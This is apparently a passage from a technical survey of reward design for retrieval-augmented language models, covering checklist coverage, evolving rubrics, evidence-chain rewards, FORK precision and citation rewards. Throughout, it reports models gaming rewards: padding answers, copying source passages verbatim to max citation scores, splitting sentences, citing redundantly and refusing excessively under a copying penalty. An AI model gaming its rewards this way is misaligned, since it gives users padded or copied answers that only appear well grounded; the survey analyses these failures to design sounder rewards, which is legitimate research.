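The 450-word answer covers two more points, which just about offsets the penalty for its extra length. The 600-word answer covers the most points but gets the lowest reward. With these values, even a complete 600-word answer would score 0.37, less than a 300-word answer that covers four points. If the threshold is the same for every question, a 600-word answer incurs the same penalty whether the question requires that length or the model has padded the answer.

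Wang and colleagues tested the trained model on LongFact, a benchmark of questions that need long factual answers. Fact recall measures how fully an answer covers the facts in a reference answer.

| Method | LongFact fact recall |
|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, no further training | 49.6 |
| RioRAG | 72.8 |
| RioRAG without the length term | 56.2 |
| GRPO with a 32-billion-parameter judge model's score | 54.7 |
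| RioRAG with the checklist built directly from whole pages | 37.0 |

Removing the length penalty lowers recall by 16.6 points, which is surprising because longer answers have more room for facts. Without the penalty, answers grew much longer during training while the reward hardly changed. Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking, but drift is a better description because the extra length earned almost no reward. GRPO's length bias could cause such a drift. Some answers may also have hit the 4,096-token limit before reaching their main points.

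The model trained with checklists built from whole pages scored 37.0, well below the score with no training. Training with a poor checklist can apparently make a model worse, though a gap that large could also mean that this training run went wrong.

RioRAG's hallucination score on RAGChecker was 20.9, compared with 37.0 for plain retrieval. RAGChecker is a benchmark that traces the facts in an answer back to the retrieved pages, and its hallucination score counts incorrect facts that no page supports. Faithfulness, the proportion of correct facts that the pages support, rose from 45.3 to 58.2. The reward does not directly penalize false statements. Hallucination probably fell because every point on the checklist comes from the pages, so the model gets a higher reward for drawing on them than for adding its own material, and the length term penalizes additions. A model fine-tuned on written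 examples did nearly as well on hallucination, at 22.6, but its faithfulness was only 30.2.

### What a checklist leaves out

If the checklist for the earlier question of when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened has only one item, the date 19 March 1932, an answer that gives this date but wrongly adds that the arch spans 900 metres gets full marks, because the checklist doesn't cover the arch. A checklist can catch an error only when the error replaces a required point. Checking each claim in the answer would catch the wrong span but not an omission.

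Errors in the retrieved pages also carry over into the checklist. One of the three retrieved documents wrongly gives 1923 as the year the bridge opened. When sources conflict, Wang and colleagues instruct the merging model to record both claims, attributing each to some of the sources. The checklist could then contain a single item stating that some sources give 1932 and others 1923. "It opened in 1932" covers only half of that item, while an answer that repeats both dates covers all of it. Requiring both claims is sensible when experts disagree, but here it rewards the model for repeating a mistake. If the search returns only the wrong page, the correct answer gets no credit.

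The wording and order of the answer don't affect the score either. Disconnected sentences that state every point get the same reward as a well-organized explanation of the same length. Wang and colleagues note that their reward does not capture style, coherence or readability, which they suggest could affect which answers people prefer.

### Rubrics that change during training

A deep research agent is a language model that plans and runs its own searches, reads what it finds and writes a long report. Its pages differ from one attempt to the next, so designers can't simply turn one fixed set of pages into a checklist. They typically have a language model write a rubric for each question. The rubric's criteria $r_1,\dots,r_K$ have weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$, and a judge model scores the report $y$ on each one:

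$$S(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k} w_k\,\mathrm{Judge}(r_k,y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with judge scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 and gives negative weights to criteria that describe faults. If every weight is 1 and every criterion names a fact, the score equals ordinary coverage.

A language model that writes criteria from memory tends to make them vague. It can write "The response should discuss benchmarks" without knowing any benchmarks, but a report can satisfy that criterion by mentioning the topic in passing or by inventing a few names. Shao and colleagues found that only 22% of criteria written from memory included anything specific about what the report should contain, compared with 56% when the model first received search results for the question.

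The method starts from these search-based criteria and adds new ones during training. At each step, the policy writes several reports on the same question. GPT-4.1 reads the reports and the material their searches found, then writes a few criteria that separate the better reports from the worse ones. Positive criteria cover strengths and newly discovered facts that the rubric lacks, while negative criteria describe bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate.

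To keep the rubric short, the program drops added criteria on which all the reports score the same and keeps those whose scores vary most. This suits GRPO, because a criterion that every report satisfies has no effect on the advantages. The initial criteria stay in place throughout, so the policy still loses reward if it stops meeting them.

In a small demonstration, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey paper about RAG. Some of the answers contained Python code, which no criterion prohibited at first. The evolving rubric soon included a criterion against irrelevant code, and the model then produced less of it. A run with a fixed rubric had no such correction.

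In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 example research sessions and then trained it by reinforcement learning with the evolving rubrics on about 9,000 questions. Its average score on four benchmarks covering scientific literature, health and general research was 53.9 after fine-tuning and 65.6 after reinforcement learning. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model with 30 billion parameters, scored 50.0, and OpenAI's Deep Research scored 64.9. The lead over Tongyi comes partly from citations, which count towards one of the benchmarks and which Tongyi does not produce.

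Evolving the rubrics accounts for only a small part of this gain. A model trained with only the initial search-based criteria scored at most 2 points lower on average, though the gap was widening as training went on. A shorter experiment of 500 steps compared different kinds of fixed rubric. The average score started at 54.7 and reached 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with criteria written from memory, and 56.7 with search-based criteria. Almost all of the improvement came from the scientific literature benchmark, where search-based criteria raised the score from 73.4 to 82.8. Scores on the other three benchmarks barely changed or fell slightly. The training questions in that experiment were all scientific, so this pattern may be due more to the questions than to the rubrics.

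The judge does not have to be a strong model. When Qwen3-8B both wrote and applied the rubrics, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the GPT models. Shao and colleagues also found that the runs with the highest training reward did not always score best on the benchmarks. They suspect that policies learn the preferences of the judge used in training.

### Linking the points into a chain of evidence

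Some questions have a short answer that a program can check but that takes many steps to find. An invented example is "In which town was the company based that built both an arch bridge opened in an Australian harbour in 1932 and an arch bridge opened over an English river in 1928?" The answer is Middlesbrough, home of Dorman Long, which built the Sydney Harbour Bridge and the Tyne Bridge. A model could recognize the Sydney bridge and look up its builder without ever checking the English one. Rewarding only the correct answer would reinforce this shortcut, which will fail on questions where the skipped condition changes the answer.

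Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, use the question itself as a source of rubric items. A language model breaks the question into simple statements about unnamed things. In the example, there are five:

- Bridge X is an arch bridge that opened in an Australian harbour in 1932.
- Bridge Y is an arch bridge that opened over an English river in 1928.
- The company built Bridge X.
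- The company built Bridge Y.
- The company was based in the town.

An item counts only if it passes three checks. First, the final response must name everything the item refers to. Second, the pages that the response cites must fully support the item once those names are filled in. Third, the item must connect to the final answer through other supported items. The program checks this connection by treating names and supported items as points in a network and following the links outward from the answer.

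Suppose the model finds a different arch bridge that opened over an English river in 1928 but that Dorman Long did not build. The statement about Bridge Y is then true and has a citation, but nothing connects it to the company or the town. The connection check reduces the number of satisfied items from four to three out of five, for a rubric score of 0.6. The program also reads at most 20 cited pages, to stop the model from citing everything it has seen.

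The full reward combines this score, $R_r$, with the correctness of the answer, $R_o$, which is 0 or 1:

$$R=(1-\alpha)R_o+\alpha\,R_o\,\hat R_r$$

Here $\hat R_r$ is the rubric score divided by the highest rubric score in the group, and α is 0.3. A wrong answer always gets 0. If the best response in the group satisfied all five items, the response above gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88.

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 2,234 synthetic questions and tested them on four search benchmarks. These are the average accuracies when the models could use twice as much text as in reinforcement learning:

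| | 4-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on examples | 30.3 | 37.6 |
| GRPO, correct answer only | 28.7 | 37.0 |
| GRPO, correct answer and rubric | 36.6 | 43.0 |

Training on correctness alone had helped within the original text limit, but with a longer limit it left both models slightly worse than before training. The models also searched less and less during this training. With the rubric, their searches fell at first and then rose, which fits the explanation that they were checking more of each question's conditions.

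On questions that all versions of the larger model answered correctly, the version trained on correctness satisfied an average of 4.0 out of about ten rubric items, and the version trained with the rubric satisfied 5.2. Even the better version documented only about half of the chain behind its correct answers.

Removing the connection check lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average from 36.6 to 31.9, because the policy learned to find things that fitted isolated statements but had no bearing on the answer. In a separate variation, giving the rubric reward to wrong answers as well lowered the average from 36.6 to 27.1, below the level before reinforcement learning. If most answers in a group are wrong, a well-documented wrong answer can score above the group's average, and training then makes it more likely.

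The method depends on questions that spell out all their conditions. An ordinary request, such as a comparison of two treatments, doesn't list the points a good report should contain. The training still carried over somewhat to long reports. On DeepResearch Bench, which tests agents on writing them, the larger model scored 42.0, compared with 39.3 after training on correctness alone.

### Writing the question after the rubric

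For open-ended reports, *DeepRubric* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence first and then writes a question to match. Usually the question comes first, so the model writing the rubric has to guess what the person wanted and what evidence exists.

The process begins with a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers. A language model turns the topic into a broad question, retrieves documents and proposes narrower questions, keeping those that the documents can answer. Repeating this produces a tree up to three levels deep, with about 55 questions on average. The model then works back up from the narrowest questions, combining them into one research request and a rubric of about seven criteria. Some criteria require a fact from the documents, and others a comparison or an inference. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, then checks that the criteria have evidence behind them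 and match the request. It revised 91.5% of the 9,838 candidates and discarded 7.9%.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the result, with the rubric making up half of the reward. They mainly compare it with a version of DR Tulu trained for 1,900 steps. The table also includes the final DR Tulu model, which trained for longer.

| | Scientific literature (SQAv2) | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average | GPU-hours of reinforcement learning |
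|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, 1,900 steps | 86.8 | 74.3 | 43.4 | 68.2 | 9,700 |
| DR Tulu, final model | 88.3 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 69.8 | 27,000 |
| DeepRubric | 86.0 | 75.2 | 43.6 | 68.3 | 750 |

DeepRubric matches the 1,900-step model with about a thirteenth of the GPU-hours and comes within 1.5 points of the final model with a thirty-sixth. GPU-hours exaggerate the difference somewhat, because DeepRubric's agents searched a local copy of the documents during training, while DR Tulu's had to wait for live search services. Measured by the number of reports written during training, the gap with the 1,900-step model is still about sevenfold. Doubling the number of training questions raised DeepRubric's average to 69.4.

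A more direct test kept the training questions fixed and changed only the rubrics. After 75 steps, the average score was 67.1 with evidence-first rubrics, 64.8 with rubrics written from the question alone, and 63.3 with rubrics written from the question plus search results. Part of the evidence-first lead comes from the test's design, since the questions came from the same trees as those rubrics and other rubric writers had to reconstruct what the trees contained. Adding search results lowered the score here, whereas Shao and colleagues found them helpful. The difference was under two points in both experiments, so neither establishes whether search results help.

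The researchers also tested the rubrics without training a model. They took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each, such as names and dates, with plausible false ones. The original scored higher than the corrupted copy 93.9% of the time with the evidence-first rubrics, against 86.8% with rubrics written from the question and search results. So specific criteria catch factual errors. But a lower score on one criterion is enough to rank a pair correctly, so the test doesn't measure how many individual errors the rubrics missed.

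The approach can't supply a rubric for a question that a user has already asked. It is also limited by its sources. Zhu and colleagues note that Wikipedia and scientific papers may not adequately cover clinical, legal or private company research.

All these rubrics score only the finished report, so training also reinforces useless searches that happen to precede a good report. *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) scores the planning, research, review and writing stages separately, and also trains the model to write reusable notes on its past attempts. Its model averaged 55.5 on four benchmarks, against 53.6 for DR Tulu after 1,900 steps, but it started at 49.2, against 46.0 for DR Tulu, so reinforcement learning added less to it. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison of 600-step runs from the same starting model, in which scoring by stage and training on notes each beat rewarding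 only the final report.

*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and credits each search or page visit only for new evidence that it contributes to a rubric item. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 61.7, compared with 58.2 for ordinary GRPO. The paper also independently ran the same tests on two older systems, giving them identical search tools. DeepRubric scored 55.2 and DR Tulu 55.5, so the two do seem to be about equally good.

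### Padding and the FORK reward

Adding a sentence can't lower a reward for coverage alone, unless a criterion happens to forbid that sentence. When it is unclear which points are on the list, the model's best strategy is to mention everything that might be. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) measured the size of this effect by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions, each with a rubric written by language models. The model answered without access to documents.

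Coverage of the rubrics rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the answers became almost four times as long. The share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. A judge model that compared the answers without seeing a rubric preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's only 3.1% of the time.

Their remedy, FORK, adds a measure of precision that is stricter than factual precision. A language model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence and decides which units help to meet which criteria. Each criterion has one credit, which it divides equally among the units that address it. If two sentences both give the opening date of a bridge, each gets half a credit. A unit is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grading model sets for the answer. A separate check decides whether the unit is factually correct. With $N_i$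 and $C_i$ equal to 1 for units that pass each test and 0 otherwise, the precision of an answer with $n$ units is

$$P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}N_iC_i$$

The reward combines $P$ with coverage, $R$:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

Here β sets the relative importance of coverage and is unrelated to the β in the KL penalty. At β = 1, coverage and precision count equally. If a response consists of two correct sentences that together meet every criterion, coverage, precision and the reward are all 1. Adding six true sentences that meet no criterion leaves coverage at 1 but lowers precision to 0.25 and the reward to 0.4. A reward based on S/T would not penalize this filler.

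| Training on medical questions | Coverage | Necessary and correct | Average length | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, plus general criteria against padding and errors | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Coverage, with new criteria at every step | 38.7 | 26.8 | 8,736 | 10.6% |
| Judge model's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4% |
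| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% |

FORK keeps most of the gain in coverage with answers well under half as long. Adding two criteria that forbid padding and errors hardly helps, probably because they are a small part of a long rubric. Writing new criteria at every step doesn't stop the padding either. That method resembles DR Tulu's, but it derives its criteria by comparing answers without any search results, so DR Tulu may not have the same problem.

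The results hold on other questions. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, the judge preferred FORK's answers to those of the original model 74.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for coverage-only training, at nearly the same coverage. On scientific questions from ResearchQA, FORK raised the preference rate from 16.1% to 67.1%, but its shorter answers reduced coverage from 64.4 to 58.9.

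The evidence for including some measure of precision is stronger than the evidence for FORK's credit system. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the credits with a direct request to judge whether each sentence was necessary, the preference rate on the medical test fell from 68.0% to 44.0%. But when they used a different prompt for the final comparison, the two versions were nearly equal, at 84.8% and 84.6%.

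Unlike RioRAG's length term, FORK can distinguish a long answer that needs its length from one that doesn't. But it depends more on the rubric being complete. A plain coverage reward ignores a true and useful sentence that no criterion covers, whereas FORK counts the sentence as unnecessary and lowers the reward. For example, if the rubric's author forgot a drug interaction, FORK would penalize an answer for warning about it.

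## Rewarding citations that support the text

Most of the rewards above score what an answer contains but not whether a reader can check it. The reward from Zhang and colleagues is an exception, since its rubric items count only if the cited pages support them. Rewarding citations is stricter than rewarding grounding because the documents a sentence cites must support it, whereas grounding requires support only somewhere in the retrieved set.

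### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen et al., 2023) gives the standard definitions. Its benchmark, ALCE, uses an entailment model φ that returns 1 if a passage implies a sentence and 0 otherwise.

Citation recall is the share of sentences that are supported by their cited passages. A sentence $s$ scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages $C$, joined together, entail it.

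Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentence. A citation to passage $c$ is irrelevant if $c$ does not support the sentence alone and the other cited passages support it without $c$:

$$\phi(c,s)=0\quad\text{and}\quad\phi(C\setminus\{c\},s)=1$$

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has full support and the citation is not irrelevant.

In the earlier example of three documents about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, document 1 gives the opening date, document 2 calls the bridge Sydney's best-loved landmark and wrongly gives its opening year as 1923, and document 3 gives the span of the arch.

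| Sentence | Documents cited | Cited documents support it | Citations that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened on 19 March 1932. | 1 and 3 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Open since 1932, it has a 503-metre main arch. | 1 and 3 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It is Sydney's best-loved landmark. | None | No | – |

Citation recall is 2/3, or 0.67, because the third sentence doesn't cite document 2, which supports it. That sentence would pass a grounding check but fails the citation check. Citation precision is 3/4, or 0.75, because the first sentence cites document 3 without needing it. The second sentence needs both documents it cites, because neither gives both the date and the span.

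If a fourth document also gave the opening date, the first sentence could cite it without a penalty. Gao and colleagues allowed this because human writers often cite several sources for an important claim. Li and Ng (2024), in *Think&Cite*, use a stricter rule, under which a citation counts only if the sentence would be unsupported without it. If two documents each give the date, citing either one alone scores 1, but citing both scores 0 for each. Li and Ng use the score to guide a search for better answers, not to train the model.

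Gao and colleagues found that the entailment model agreed with human annotators on 85.1% of citation recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments. About a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant were acceptable to the annotators, mainly because it cannot detect partial support. A reward based on these judgments would penalize the language model for many reasonable citations.

### Rewarding each sentence and each citation

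Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, used the two scores for training. Their starting model, LLaMA-2-7B, hardly ever cited anything, so they first fine-tuned it on answers from ChatGPT. This step alone raised its citation recall from 14.1 to 74.8 on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each have several correct answers.

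They then applied three rewards, each attached to a particular token:

- Correctness gives +0.2 for each required point in the answer and −0.2 for each missing one. The sum goes on the answer's final token.
- Citation recall gives +0.2 or −0.2 for each sentence, on the sentence's last token.
- Citation precision gives +0.2 or −0.2 for each citation, on its closing bracket.

If the only required point in the bridge example is the year 1932, the answer earns 0.2 for correctness, 0.2 in total for its three sentences, and 0.4 for its four citations, which adds up to 0.8. The whole-answer version that Huang and colleagues used for comparison assigns the entire 0.8 to the final token.

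A single score at the end of the answer doesn't show which citation was unnecessary. PPO's value model can eventually learn that citing document 3 after the first sentence lowers the expected reward, but only from many answers in which other things also vary. With local placement, the model receives the −0.2 as soon as it finishes writing the citation. At Huang and colleagues' settings, PPO gives an unexpected reward that comes 40 tokens later only about an eighth of the weight of an immediate one.

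Both versions give the same total reward, so in principle they favour the same policy. Placing rewards locally can make training more efficient, but any trick that raises the total in one version also raises it in the other.

The table shows results on ASQA and on ELI5, whose questions call for explanations. Rejection sampling means generating several candidates and fine-tuning the model on the one with the highest reward.

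| LLaMA-2-7B | ASQA required points | ASQA citation recall | ASQA citation precision | ELI5 citation recall | ELI5 citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating ChatGPT | 35.6 | 74.8 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, whole-answer | 34.3 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 51.8 | 49.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, local | 36.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| Rejection sampling, whole-answer | 38.0 | 74.9 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 49.0 |
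| Rejection sampling, local | 40.1 | 76.7 | 74.4 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| Both methods, whole-answer | 37.3 | 74.9 | 69.4 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| Both methods, local | 40.1 | 77.8 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

In reinforcement learning, placing rewards locally adds about two points of citation precision and makes almost no difference to citation recall. The advantage is larger with rejection sampling, but there the local version compares partial answers after every sentence and continues the best ones, whereas the whole-answer version picks from 16 finished answers. The local version is a better search for good examples, so its larger advantage is weak evidence about credit assignment.

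The gains also carried over to ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions that the model had not trained on. The share of sentences with cited support rose from 51.3% after imitation to 66.1% after both local methods, but factual precision rose only from 83.5% to 83.8%.

Huang and colleagues also tried training on one goal at a time, using rejection sampling. QAMPARI, the third dataset, has questions whose answers are lists, such as the films an actor appeared in.

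| Rewards used | ASQA points | ASQA citation recall | QAMPARI points | QAMPARI citation recall | ELI5 points | ELI5 citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40.2 | 77.7 | 17.5 | 20.6 | 11.9 | 61.3 |
| Correctness only | 41.3 | 49.5 | 23.1 | 16.0 | 13.6 | 41.1 |
| Citations only | 39.8 | 79.4 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 11.2 | 62.9 |

Without the citation rewards, the model covers more points, but the support for its sentences drops sharply. Without the correctness reward, its coverage of the required points falls little on ASQA and ELI5 but by more than a quarter on QAMPARI. With all three rewards, the model covers fewer points on QAMPARI and ELI5 than with the correctness reward alone, so there is a trade-off between coverage and citation support.

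### Matching citations to a known list

Some datasets include labels for the documents needed to answer each question. A program can then score citations by comparing document numbers, without an entailment model.

Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-RL*, train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on questions that require combining facts from two to four documents. The citation reward is

$$R_{\text{cite}}=5\times(\text{share of needed documents cited})-2\times(\text{number of wrong citations})$$

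A correct answer adds another 5. If a question needs two documents, citing both earns 5, citing one earns 2.5, and citing both plus an irrelevant one earns 3. Citing all ten documents supplied with the question would earn −11. Citing a document raises the average reward if the document has more than a 44% chance of being needed. For a question that needs four documents, each correct citation earns less, so the break-even chance rises to 62%.

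Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent RAG*, make the model list its evidence before it reasons and answers. The list gets a tiered score:

- 1 if it matches the labelled documents exactly
- 0.5 if it includes at least one of them but isn't an exact match
- 0 otherwise

Correct formatting and an exactly matching answer also earn 1 each. A response that is perfect on all three gets a bonus of 10, totaling 13, while a correct answer with one document missing from its evidence list gets 2.5. Without the bonus, the tiers would do little to discourage excessive citation, because listing every document earns the same 0.5 as missing one out of four.

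Both methods report large gains on the same three datasets. Citation F1 combines the share of needed documents that the model cites with the share of its citations that are needed. The "mixed" version of RAG-RL was trained with at most one irrelevant document per question in the first half of training and the full set in the second.

| Score | Model | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
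| Citation F1 | Before training | 36.5 | 40.2 | 25.4 |
| Citation F1 | RAG-RL, full set throughout | 73.9 | 77.1 | 53.1 |
| Citation F1 | RAG-RL, mixed | 81.6 | 76.4 | 64.5 |
| Tiered evidence score | Before training | 68.3 | 67.3 | 48.4 |
| Tiered evidence score | After Ren and colleagues' training | 91.3 | 90.8 | 59.5 |

Some of the gain in citation F1 comes from learning the format. With a reward for formatting alone, the mixed version reached 42.2 on MuSiQue, over 40% of the way from 25.4 to 64.5. The untrained model probably lost many points because it didn't put its citations where the grader checked for them.

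The tiered scores are higher than the share of evidence lists that were exactly right, because a partial match gets half credit. A model that always listed one correct document but never the full set would score 50, so the 59.5 on MuSiQue could mean that as few as a fifth of the lists were exactly right.

Ren and colleagues also trained a version without the bonus. On HotpotQA, its evidence score fell from 86.2 at step 25 to 13.6 at step 95, while the share of correct answers rose slightly, from 58.4% to 60.4%. They conclude that the bonus keeps the policy from taking shortcuts. But a shortcut should raise the reward, and the total of the three remaining components, measured on the test questions, fell from about 2.4 to 1.6. The training run seems to have become unstable, and the bonus may have helped by giving a much stronger signal.

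Unlike entailment, matching doesn't reward a model for copying a document's wording. But it doesn't check the text either. A model can list the right two documents, misdescribe both and still get full marks for evidence, since only the short final answer has to be correct. Matching also penalizes citing a document that supports the answer but isn't on the dataset's list. This matters little in the three datasets, whose builders chose the documents so that the answer depends on particular ones, but on the open web several pages may support the same statement.

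The main practical constraint is the labels these rewards require. RAG-RL and Ren and colleagues' method need the correct answer and a list of the necessary documents for every training question. *GenProve* (2026) needs more labelling. Each sentence of its reference answer must be labelled with its source sentences and with whether it quotes, condenses or draws an inference from them. Huang, Hu and colleagues' citation rewards need an entailment model but no source labels, though their correctness reward needs a list of required points.

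### Recovering the paper an author cited

Scientific papers are a ready source of labels, because their authors have already chosen the citations. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) take a passage from a published paper, hide its one citation and have a model look for the missing source. The model has five actions in which to search Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, read what it finds and choose a paper. The reward is 1 if it picks the paper the author cited and 0 otherwise.

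They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 350 passages from 2024 papers. On 299 passages from 2025, the model's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 59.8%. Most of the improvement came from better searches. The right paper appeared in the search results 68.1% of the time, up from 58.6%. When it did appear, the model chose it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. Accuracy on biomedical papers also rose, from 42.9% to 54.1%. Gemma 4 31B, a larger open model without this training, scored 72.0% on the 2025 passages.

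Choi and colleagues call the author's choice of citation a proxy for faithful attribution and leave checking whether the source supports the text to a separate step. But an author may cite a paper that doesn't support the sentence, perhaps after copying the reference from somebody else, and the model is then rewarded for finding it. The model gets no reward for choosing a different paper that supports the sentence equally well or better. Authors also cite papers to credit a method or point to related work, in which case there may be no claim to support. The reward is a reasonable way to teach a model to find sources, but used alone, it wouldn't protect against citing a real and relevant paper for something the paper doesn't show.

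### Raising the score without better sourcing

Entailment-based citation rewards check whether the cited text supports the claim, but a policy can raise them without choosing better sources. As with grounding rewards, a false source is enough, so "The bridge opened in 1923" gets full marks if it cites document 2, which gives that date incorrectly.

Huang, Hu and colleagues' reward also favours citing several documents when the model is unsure. Suppose one of two documents supports a sentence and the model can't tell which. Citing one at random earns +0.4 or −0.4, for an average of 0. Citing both earns +0.2 for the sentence, +0.2 for the right citation and −0.2 for the wrong one, for a guaranteed total of 0.2. Nobody tested whether the policy learned this, but redundant citations made up 32% of the citation errors that Huang and colleagues found in a sample of 30 answers from their best model.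 In one answer, the model described quantum spin from memory and cited two passages that didn't contain the information. The most common error, at 63%, was misinterpreting the cited passages. In one case, the model mistook the title of a singer's solo album for the name of a band.

Splitting text into smaller statements can raise the score too. "The bridge opened in 1932 and carries trains", citing document 1, has a citation recall of 0 because the document doesn't mention trains. Written as two sentences, the same content has a recall of 0.5. The split may help a reader see which half lacks support. But because the reward adds up over sentences, a model could also split one fully supported sentence into two, repeat the citation and earn 0.8 instead of 0.4. The formula allows this, but the experiments didn't measure whether it happens. On ExpertQA, at least, the best model wrote 6,256 sentences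 in total, down from 7,293 before the reward training.

That decline could instead have come from models leaving out claims that are hard to cite. A sentence with one citation earns 0.4 if the document supports it and loses 0.4 if not, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if the document is more likely than not to support it. Models probably drop comparisons, caveats and conclusions drawn from several documents first, because these are harder to write accurately and harder for entailment models to verify. The evidence for this is indirect. Coverage on QAMPARI fell when citations were the only goal, but no experiment tracked which kinds of claims disappeared.

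### Copying from the sources

Copying is a more reliable way to raise an entailment score, since a passage nearly always implies its own sentences. Gao and colleagues tested this by submitting the top retrieved passage as the answer and citing that same passage. It scored 99.4% on both citation recall and citation precision. Its first two sentences alone scored 98.7% on both, but contained only 18.9% of the required answers on ASQA, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT.

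Huang, Hu and colleagues noticed that their models took more of their wording from the sources after training, but they gave no figures. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in detail. Its basic reward is the share of sentences that the retrieved passages support. The reward checks each sentence against all the passages, so it measures grounding rather than citation, but a model can exploit either kind of reward by copying in the same way.

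They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words belong to verbatim matches of five or more words with the passages. Other sentences are authored. In a collection of answers that people had labelled, 12.2% of the authored sentences were unsupported, against 1.9% of the copied ones. If $s_a$ and $s_c$ are the support rates for authored and copied sentences, and ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, the reward is

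$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a)$$

With the human figures, raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.8 increases the reward from 0.92 to 0.96, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

Training on this reward had large effects on Qwen3.5-9B. In the table, a sentence counts as empty if the question alone supports it, as with "The song was released" in reply to a question about when a song came out.

| Training, tested on ASQA | Supported sentences (%) | Required answers found (%) | Copied text (%) | Refusals (%) | Empty sentences (%) | Words per answer |
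|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 | 74 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 14 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 | 60 |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 37 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 | 56 |

Without a penalty, the model learned to give very short, mostly copied answers. The KL penalty prevented the increase in copying, but refusals more than doubled. Penalizing copying directly made the model refuse most questions. Every version got a higher reward than the original model but found fewer of the required answers.

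Scoring sentences separately didn't prevent copying either. Pham and colleagues trained four models with a reward for each supported sentence, and all four copied more than before on each of five sets of questions. This fits the point about local placement, that assigning credit more precisely doesn't help if the reward favors the wrong behavior.

Their own method, Authored-Sentence Credit, changes what earns a reward. A sentence gets credit only if it is authored, isn't empty and has support in the passages. The credit grows with the verifier's confidence $p$ that the passages support the sentence:

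$$\text{credit}=\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)$$

The reward is 0 for a confidence of 0.5 or less, 0.49 for 0.7 and 0.93 for 0.95. The program then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the eight answers sampled for the question, so being in a good answer can't help a copied sentence.

Across the five sets, the average number of supported authored sentences per answer rose from 2.2 to 3.0 for Qwen3.5-9B. The share of authored sentences without support fell from 4.7% to 2.9%, and copied text fell from 28% to 22%. Human annotators confirmed the improvement for Llama-3.1-8B on ELI5, where the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% before training to 24.8% after. Two judge models rated the answers about as good as those of the original models, and better than those of models trained with the other rewards.

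The copying test only compares strings, so it counts a close paraphrase as authored. In most combinations, though, the trained models wrote fewer near-copies than the original models. The test would be counterproductive for a system like GopherCite, which is supposed to quote its sources word for word. The method also doesn't check citations. A designer could replace "the passages" with "the cited passages" in the support test, but Pham and colleagues didn't try this.

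This method gives no credit for refusals, so the trained models declined fewer questions than the original models did. Some of these were questions that the passages didn't answer, and on those the judge preferred the original model's refusal.

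## Rewarding refusal when the evidence is missing

Suppose a search for the Sydney Harbour Bridge's opening date returns only the document about the span of its arch. A model that must stay within its documents should say that it couldn't find the answer. Most of the rewards above don't encourage this. Under exact match, declining scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores lower than declining.

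### When answering pays

Let a correct answer earn $a$, a wrong answer $-b$ and declining $c$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $pa-(1-p)b$ on average. That is more than $c$ when

$$p>\frac{c+b}{a+b}$$

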